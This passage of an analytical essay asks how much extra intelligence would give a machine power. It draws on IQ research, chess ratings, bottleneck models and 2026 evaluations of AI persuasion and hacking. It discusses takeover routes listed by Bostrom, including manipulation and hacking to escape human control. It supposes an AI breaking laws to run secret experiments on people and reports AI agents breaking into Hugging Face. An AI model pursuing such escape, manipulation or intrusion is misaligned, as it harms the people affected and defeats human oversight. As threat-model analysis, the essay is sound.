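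The Swedish plateau is compatible with earnings that keep rising with intelligence. Keuschnigg and colleagues examined how able the best-paid men were. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of research on IQ and earnings, describes another Swedish study that examined how well paid the most able men were. It found that earnings rose fastest with ability among men with the lowest scores and at a similar rate across the rest of the range. Both results can be true if very able men usually earn good salaries but most of the extremely high salaries go to other men.

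The Finnish data also make it hard to single out intelligence as the cause. Of the three parts of the test, arithmetic was most strongly related to earnings, and it partly measures what people learned at school. The army also gave conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the motivation to lead. Scores on these questions were related to earnings about as strongly as cognitive scores were.

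Chief executives have more power over people than most high earners. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer matched Swedish test scores with company records. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5 percent on a combination of cognitive ability, other psychological traits and height. But for every head of a large company, more than a hundred managers had a better combination than his and did not run a large company.

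In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians scored higher on intelligence tests, on average, than the people they represented, even after allowing for family background. But according to Linköping University, differences in prestige among leading occupations, including member of parliament, judge, doctor and accountant, were unrelated to ability. People who enter parliament therefore seem to be cleverer than average, but not the cleverest.

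Grace reports that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those with an average IQ, or about $200 to $600 per point. Jay Zagorsky reached a similar estimate in *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (2007), using a long-running survey of Americans born around 1960. Wealth might be a better measure of power than income, because it can buy companies and pay for campaigns, but Zagorsky found no clear relationship between wealth and IQ after holding other characteristics constant. Holding them constant can hide part of intelligence's effect, for instance if intelligence helped someone get the education that made them rich. Still, the result suggests that clever people are not especially good at turning a given set of advantages into a fortune.

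Pay can also rise because of where people work. Finance pay rose sharply over several decades, and if talent were the reason, the industry should have been attracting more talented people. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg found no improvement in talent, on average or at the top, in Swedish and American data. They concluded that finance workers were earning rising "rents", meaning pay beyond what their skills would bring elsewhere.

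### The narrow-range reply

Defenders of intelligence can answer that all this evidence comes from people, whose minds are nearly alike. If everyone were between 170 and 172 centimetres tall, height would explain almost nothing about who won at basketball, but a three-metre player would still be formidable. The 7 percent figure is limited in the same way, because the share of variance a cause explains depends on how much the cause varies.

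The size of IQ's effect on income doesn't show how much power intelligence brings, because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. Thirty IQ points may be worth $10,000 a year, but nobody can say whether they represent a 5 percent increase in intelligence or a doubling. An extra $10,000 would be a large return on a 5 percent increase but a small one on a doubling, in which case the critics would be right to be unimpressed.

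Grace argues that the human range is wide, because in some skills, such as chess, the gap between mediocre and excellent players is large compared with the whole range below mediocre. This is good evidence about performance, but strong chess players have also practised for years, so the range of skill could be wide even if the range of individual intelligence is narrow. The reply that the human range is narrow therefore works only for individual intelligence. Some people can run a country and others can barely run a household, so people differ enormously in their ability to achieve goals.

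A few people also seem to have had intelligence far above the usual range. John von Neumann, whom Grace calls "mythically smart", astonished other leading mathematicians with his speed. He had real influence on American weapons policy and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission from 1955. President Eisenhower, who appointed him, had no comparable gift for mathematics but had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and won an election. One case is weak evidence, especially since von Neumann may not have wanted to be president. But his career fits the pattern in the larger studies, in which great ability gets a person a good position in an organization that somebody else controls.

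The leadership studies provide little evidence about machines far more intelligent than people, because almost everyone studied was within two or three standard deviations of average intelligence. If each further standard deviation continued to add 0.27 standard deviations of leadership, an agent ten standard deviations above the average person would lead better than about 99.7 percent of people. Roughly one person in 290 leads that well, so a large city has thousands of them. But the line may not continue straight, and if Antonakis and colleagues are right, it had already begun to bend downwards within the range studied. There could equally be a threshold above the human range beyond which intelligence brings much more power, as there may have been between chimpanzees and humans. The narrow-range reply therefore protects the marginal claim, about intelligence above the human level, from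 most of this evidence, but provides no evidence for it.

### Rivals, ambition and compounding

Intelligent people also spend much of their lives competing with one another. A student who was the best in her school may be average at a leading law firm, because her intelligence got her the job but no longer sets her apart. This helps explain why intelligence predicts so little within a single profession or company. It does not explain the results for conscripts, because those studies compared each man with nearly all others his age. In Simonton's theory, competition is also a reason for leaders to be cleverer than their group, because cleverer leaders have fewer critics.

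Perhaps many of the most able people don't want power. Terviö cites research on Finnish inventors that fits this suggestion. About 7 percent of men with the highest score on the test of visual reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of men who scored below the median. Intelligence seems to be more strongly connected with inventing things than with leading people, and men who work in laboratories may do so because they like it.

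However, a lack of ambition cannot explain everything. In the Finnish data, men with higher cognitive scores tended to score higher on the questionnaire about confidence and motivation, with a correlation of 0.41. Most people want more money even if they don't want to run for office, yet intelligence is only moderately related to income too. Grace adds that people who become very rich or famous through their minds are often writers, actors or comedians, who display their intelligence. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, are less often rewarded so richly. If intelligence were that useful for strategy, she would expect using it to be rewarded at least as well as displaying it. She admits that this may be an accident of which fields give most of the rewards to a few stars.

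The most serious reply is that small advantages compound. Someone whose better judgement earns an extra 1 percent a year on her investments will be about 49 percent richer after forty years than someone who started with the same amount. If intelligence led to power mainly in this way, it should be more closely related to wealth than to income, because wealth accumulates, but Zagorsky found the reverse. Luck also compounds, since an early promotion leads to better jobs whether or not the person deserved it. This is one reason Keuschnigg and colleagues expected ability to matter less at the top.

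A defender can say that human careers are too short for the effect to show. Grace imagines Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else, and questions the assumption that Charlotte will eventually have more control. The answer depends on their starting resources and growth rates. Suppose David starts with a hundred times Charlotte's resources and his grow by 5 percent a year. If hers grow by 10 percent a year, she needs 99 years to catch up, which is longer than a human career. If hers grow by 50 percent, she needs 13. A machine could continue for longer than a human career, so it might overtake David even at 10 percent growth, provided that it owned its resources and David did not stop it. He would have most of a century to notice it catching up and respond.

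## What additional intelligence can and cannot achieve

Charlotte overtakes David only because the example gives her resources a higher growth rate. Whether a more intelligent agent would progress that much faster depends on what it is trying to do. Even a far more intelligent player cannot beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe, but a slightly better mathematician may prove a theorem that no one else could. The marginal claim, that intelligence above the human level would bring a large gain in power, is therefore probably true of some tasks and false of others.

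### Headroom

*Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Grace describes three kinds of task with little headroom. In the first, such as solving a Rubik's cube, people already come close to the best result. In the second, existing solutions already provide most of the possible value. A fork is useful mainly because it has a handle with prongs at the end, so a machine might improve forks faster than human designers do and still never make one twice as good. Tasks of the third kind are so hard that extra ability soon stops helping. For example, Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

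Grace expects machines to have plenty of room to outdo people where people use clumsy methods. A person can hold only a few digits in mind, so somebody could have predicted before calculators existed that machines would do arithmetic far faster. Grace suspects that people often reuse mental machinery from one activity for another, and says she thinks about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water. Machines could also do much better where thinking time limits how fast work gets done, or where theory shows that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen. In contests, a side can always gain by improving, because the better side wins however good both sides are. But if prosecutors and defence lawyers all get equally brilliant AI assistants, the verdicts may stay much as they were.

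Grace guesses that headroom is large overall but calls the question open. Her examples may understate it, because a task with little headroom can serve a goal that has much more. By 1880 there was probably little left to improve in the horse-drawn carriage, but cars and aircraft later gave people a far better way to travel.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in a 2026 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, thinks intelligence itself has little room to improve. He defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how much an agent can do with the information it has. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because further polishing hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He grants that machines will also have faster processing and perfect memory, though he thinks people get much of the same benefit from external tools. Even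 if Chollet is right about the ratio, that doesn't limit processing speed or the number of copies, which could still make the marginal claim true.

Lukas Gloor, in his conversation with Baumann, considers environments instead of tasks. He expects intelligence to help most in an environment that follows regular laws, varies a great deal, supplies plenty of data and still contains undiscovered tricks. It also helps if earlier people have filled the environment with useful things, and if a trick that works in one place works in many others, as a program runs on millions of computers. He imagines a superintelligence in the Stone Age, which would have had the same laws of nature to work with as one today, but almost no recorded data or advanced tools. In such a place experience counts for more than general ability. Gloor's example is that a lion would eat Einstein, but not necessarily a local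 hunter who knew about lions.

Gloor infers that a quick takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances, because more tools come within a machine's reach, provided nobody protects them. He also mentions poker as a case that points the other way. The best players probably have a smaller edge over average players than they did five years earlier, because training sites have spread good strategy and the game is closer to being solved. He answers that poker is narrow, while the world has far more left to discover. That is plausible, but nobody can count the remaining discoveries before making them.

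### Chaos and prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. He thought it would see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, answers that some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in measuring them grow exponentially.

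Suppose someone measures a chaotic system with an initial error of δ. After a time *t*, the error has grown to δ × e^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time *T* such that δ × e^(λ*T*) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

A measurement a thousand times more precise reduces δ to δ/1,000 and lengthens the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so the improvement adds ten days. A further ten days would require another thousandfold improvement.

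Weather forecasts roughly follow this pattern. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than a guess based on past records for the same place. Shorter forecasts have improved steadily for decades, but Heninger and Johnson suspect that this took exponentially more computing power. Small disturbances in the real atmosphere also grow faster than large ones, so better instruments probably help even less than the formula suggests.

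Physics also sets a minimum for δ. In a pinball machine where any error in the ball's position grows fivefold at each bounce, an error the width of an atom would exceed a centimetre after twelve bounces. Greater intelligence cannot remove that error, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and its speed exactly.

This rules out Laplace's all-knowing mind, but it leaves a lot to predict. Eclipses are predictable centuries ahead, and average rainfall may be easy to forecast even where nobody can say whether it will rain on a certain day next year. Smith suggests there may also be "cloud laws", regularities that are not chaotic but are too complicated for a person to grasp. Linguists never found simple laws that explain how people write, yet language models learned to write fluently. If plasma physics or economics contains similar regularities, machines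 might use them without anyone understanding how.

Human behaviour could be a mixture of the two. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how unpredictable this makes a whole brain. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think that elections and other political events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not forecast such events meaningfully better than teams of people with simple tools. This prediction is useful because it could be proved wrong. But their belief that people are near the limit is a judgement, whereas the limit for a pinball can be calculated.

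An agent that can act on a chaotic system has less need to predict it. A commenter under Heninger and Johnson's post points out that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can still control it, without foreseeing the whole game. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because a slight push now may have a large effect later. The motion of three bodies under gravity is a standard example of chaos, and in the early 1980s NASA engineers used small course corrections and repeated passes of the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with the little fuel it had left.

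People also make their surroundings more predictable. A farmer who cannot forecast next month's frost can build a greenhouse, given enough glass and labour. The limits on prediction are therefore a weak argument against the marginal claim when an agent has the means to change its surroundings, but a stronger one when it has to get something right the first time, without feedback. Controlling events also gets much harder when someone else is working towards the opposite outcome.

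### What chess ratings show

Chess is a good place to study headroom because the Elo rating system puts people and machines on one scale. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 700 points below an opponent should score about 1.7 percent of the available points.

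Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would be rated about 3,600. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and an early beginner has about 300. By these figures, the gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfection. Vinding uses this to argue against the popular picture in which a village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side on a scale that extends far above both. He adds that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating Kasparov.

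Stockfish, a free chess program, has since passed the proposed ceiling of 3,600 on widely used rating lists for computers, though these ratings come from games between programs and are not exactly comparable with human ones. There probably is a ceiling, since the best programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that organizers of computer tournaments make them begin from positions that favor one side.

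Yet even a little room for improvement above human play can decide a contest. Differences in Elo points measure how often one player beats another, and a 700-point lead is already enough to win almost every time. If the real gap is 1,000 points, the human's expected score falls from 1.7 percent to 0.3 percent, which hardly changes the result.

Games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, show how far skill can make up for missing pieces. In 2007 the program Rybka started every game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, once one of the world's top ten players, and won the match 5½–2½. In 2016 another program, Komodo, took a different small handicap in each of four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the strongest players in the world, and won one and drew three. But in 2020, when Komodo started each game without a knight, it lost 5–1 to the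 Australian grandmaster David Smerdon.

How large a handicap a program can overcome also depends on how it plays. Most programs choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. A program that is a knight down therefore rates a confusing position about the same as a simple one, because both lose against the best replies. The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained special versions to play with missing pieces. Starting without a knight, these versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games, where people have little time to think. Skill can make up for a larger shortage of material when the opponent is rushed or confused, but there is still a limit.

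Outside chess, people can use tools and allies. Grace argues that an advanced AI should be compared with a person using the best available software, not with an unaided person. An amateur who copied the moves of a good chess program could probably draw many games against the strongest program in the world. Grace expects machines that act on their own to keep an advantage in rapid exchanges, where consulting a tool takes too long, but a smaller advantage in large decisions such as how to run a research project. Her argument depends on people having tools that they can trust and that are nearly as capable as their opponent.

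### Bottlenecks

A game of chess takes little besides thinking, but most projects also need materials, experiments and other people's consent. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei considers how much extra intelligence would help when these are scarce. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help once it runs out of planes. He thinks people should likewise talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and look for what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful.

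Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists five things that would still limit it.

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells take days to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
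- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and procedures, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, had made a harsher version of this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without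 a collider. He also doubts that simulations can replace experiments, because a simulation runs faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone has to check against reality that the omission does no harm.

Kelly is convincing about cells but overstates the general case. A simulation can leave out almost everything and still be accurate if the omitted details don't matter. Astronomers can calculate where Mars will be in a century without modelling its rocks. Better thinkers might also learn something new from old collider data. Mathematics often requires no experiments, and Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Kelly accepts that AI will make science significantly faster and denies only that the results will be instant.

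A simple formula shows how much difference bottlenecks make. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a medical project takes ten years, six for thinking and four for experiments and trials. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the six years shrink to about two days. But the project still takes four years and two days, so it is only about 2.5 times faster.

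| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times faster | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Thinking a thousand times faster helps much more than thinking ten times faster only when thinking takes up nearly all of the time a job requires. If thinking takes up 60 percent of that time, a tenfold speedup already brings most of the possible gain, whereas at 99 percent the difference between the two speeds is large.

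The Manhattan Project was closer to the table's top row, where thinking is a small part of the job. Grace notes that the project still took a long time after von Neumann joined. More than 90 percent of its money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster about bomb design could not have replaced that work. A better way to produce the material would have helped, but someone would still have had to build the plant.

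Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work cannot speed up. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets a laboratory move its money around. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models research as a large set of tasks that all have to be done, with the slowest tasks holding back the rest. In his main example, if AI became infinitely good at some tasks, the rate of progress for a given budget would rise by a factor of

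1 / *r*²

where *r* is the share of spending that used to go on all the other tasks. There are two gains, which is why *r* is squared. The AI's tasks no longer take any time, and the laboratory can spend the money it saves on speeding up the others.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If AI became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, *r* would be two thirds and progress would be 2.25 times faster. If it could do only half of that third, because the rest goes on buildings, microscopes and so on, progress would be 1.44 times faster. But if AI covered the whole third and also took over 90 percent of what human researchers do, again with infinite ability, *r* would fall to one fifteenth and progress would be 225 times faster. If it took over only a quarter of the researchers' work, progress would be 4 times faster.

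Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. However intelligent it was, AI would have to take over about half of human researchers' tasks to produce a tenfold acceleration. His assumption about how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the others is based partly on a study of hundreds of research fields, but that study measured how results depended on the people in a team, so it is uncertain evidence about machines. The model may also overstate what intelligence can achieve in some fields, because a laboratory can use the money it saves to hire more technicians, but spending more doesn't make cells divide faster.

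### Evidence from programmers and a laboratory

Software should be a favourable case for AI, because programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that finish a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them.

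| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every step from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At any value below 1, even unlimited AI output would bring only a limited gain unless people also did more. They also counted new applications in four online stores. The number rose in most of them, but total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not increase. Either many of the new applications were poor or users had not found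 them yet.

The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 exaggerates the bottleneck. Lines of code are a bad measure of progress, since clumsy programs can be long, and a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. The drop from 2.8 for commits to 1.3 for releases is more informative, although developers may have adopted the tools just as they were starting something ambitious. Demirer and colleagues reduced that problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks, and they found no difference in trends before adoption.

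Work with physical materials may have tighter bottlenecks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only the internet while attempting biology tasks. About 5 percent of the people with language models completed the main series of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the others, a difference that chance easily explains. The people with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though chance could explain this difference too.

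So few people finished the trial that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the models date from mid-2025. Still, the result fits Baumann's point that some skills aren't written down, so a novice may read the correct instruction and still contaminate the dish.

Neither study tested an intelligence above the human level. The programmers and novices had imperfect assistants and were themselves part of the bottleneck. An AI that could review its own code reliably, or direct skilled technicians, would remove some of that bottleneck. The studies are better evidence of how slowly gains in one part of a job spread to the whole than of the most that intelligence could achieve.

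### Ways around a bottleneck

Amodei is more optimistic than his list of limits suggests, because he thinks intelligence gradually "routes around" them. Scientists who have to wait for animal experiments can look for a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Physicists who lack data can design a better accelerator. In the medical project, if better methods also cut the four years of experiments to one, the project would be about ten times faster instead of 2.5 times.

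Amodei's main evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

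The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists needed experiments during those 25 years to discover that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and then to find which molecules do the cutting. A brilliant researcher might have chosen those experiments sooner but would still have had to do them. Scientists' repeated success can reflect a good laboratory and generous funding as well as skill. Amodei's argument makes a large acceleration plausible, but the factor of ten is a guess, as he would probably admit, since he describes the whole essay that way.

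Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One commenter on his essay doubts anyone can be sure a bottleneck is unavoidable when machines could put more thought into it than civilization has put into any subject so far. Another expects humanlike robots to make experiments at least ten times faster. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that AI will probably design better AI but expects other factors to limit the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues instead that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than he expects.

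Smith's examples suggest that machines could also remove bottlenecks without being much more intelligent than people. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith thinks AI could learn these tricks from cameras and sensors and quickly suggest improvements. He attributes this to AI's ability to handle huge amounts of data, not to superior reasoning. The company would also have to install the sensors and try the suggestions.

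Legal and social constraints differ from the others because an agent can break them. Amodei assumes an AI that will not break laws or harm people, so it has to wait for permission. An AI that ignored those limits could skip a clinical trial and experiment on people in secret, but it would still have to wait to see whether they recovered.

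## How a superintelligence might turn thinking into control

Secret experiments on people would also take a laboratory, staff and money, and a program starts with none of them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a machine get what it lacks. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, gives the purpose of each:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
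- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support, influence decisions and escape human control
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure, or to escape
- technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn money it could spend on taking over

A machine might need only one of these skills at first. If it were good enough at AI research, for example, it could give itself social skills. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a very persuasive machine could instead get human researchers to improve it.

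Bostrom's superpowers are relative to what other agents can do. A program that can break into any bank has great power only until the banks have equally good programs to find their own weak points. Tests that compare a machine with unaided people therefore measure its ability but not whether it has a superpower.

### Persuasion

A program that can only write text could still get people to act for it, if it can reach them and they agree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, that tested how well current AI systems persuade people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

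In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then spent about 14 minutes chatting with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
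|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. After losing, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they lost again. Hackenburg and colleagues also individually rated the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and none scored above the AI's average.

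The AI won mainly by writing more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The AI's advantage was therefore speed rather than deeper insight into people, but a machine would also have that advantage outside the experiment, at least in writing.

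The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation, four and a half months after the first.

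Getting another 21 pence from a stranger is also much easier than getting a government department to change a policy, though how much easier depends partly on the department's rules. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person. Suppose all nine members of a committee oppose a proposal and a persuader talks to each of them separately. If each conversation has a 30 percent chance of success, the persuader wins a majority about 10 percent of the time. If each has a 48 percent chance, the persuader wins a majority about 45 percent of the time. But if the committee has to be unanimous, even the AI, at 48 percent, succeeds only about once in 740 attempts.

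Real committees are harder to persuade than this, because their members talk to one another, opponents reply, perhaps with an AI of their own, and weeks may pass before a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone uses the same few systems, influence could go to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also note that being persuasive doesn't guarantee access, since many platforms check who is sending a message.

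### Hacking

A system that could reliably break into computers might steal money or copy itself to machines its developers don't control. It would need a network connection, an unfixed security flaw and enough time to act before anybody noticed.

AISI tests these skills on simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a complete attack on a company takes 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a clear improvement over earlier models and the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

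Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at the first network, but no model had completed the second network before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that AISI's tests are now too easy for the latest models, which makes further progress hard to forecast.

However, the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. If a defender had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the chance of getting through unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19 percent, and a success rate of 60 percent would fall to about 12 percent. In April, before AISI tested the newer version, Help Net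 Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own.

Real companies are vulnerable too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the incident.

Whether this amounts to a superpower depends on who else has the same skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a project costing over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. If rival models reach the same level within months and defenders can use them, no single system will be far ahead for long. But defenders still have to install their fixes on every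 computer, because an attacker may need only one that they missed.

### Improving its own intelligence

Intelligence amplification could matter more than the other superpowers because it might produce all the others. It requires computing power, data and experiments as well as good ideas. AI companies already use their models to help develop new ones, but most of the evidence about how much this helps comes from the companies themselves.

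Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). To calculate this figure, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 into types, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each type of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it. The share that Claude led had been under 1 percent in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

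Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own model for the grading. The figure also measures how much of the work Claude led, not how much of the progress came from that work. The remaining tasks could include the most important ones, such as deciding what to investigate.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The growth shows that OpenAI's researchers found the tools worth using, but not how much they discovered with them.

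An outside study from November 2026 is better evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still controlled the research.

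Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is much weaker evidence than METR's own estimate. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and warned that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. But Anthropic removed a lot of detail from the November study before publication, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

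An acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself. In Good's intelligence explosion, everything depends on *k*, the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a similar quantity for present AI research. In simplified notation, it is

*k* = *r* × *u* × *c*

- *r* is how strongly extra research effort improves algorithms, the methods for training AI. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1.
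- *u* is how much research effort increases when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- *c* is how much better algorithms raise that score. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

The improvement sustains itself if *k* exceeds 1, which requires *u* to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate *u*, Cunningham and colleagues used another self-reported figure, a fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff. They spread that gain over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since February 2025, which gives about 9 percent per point.

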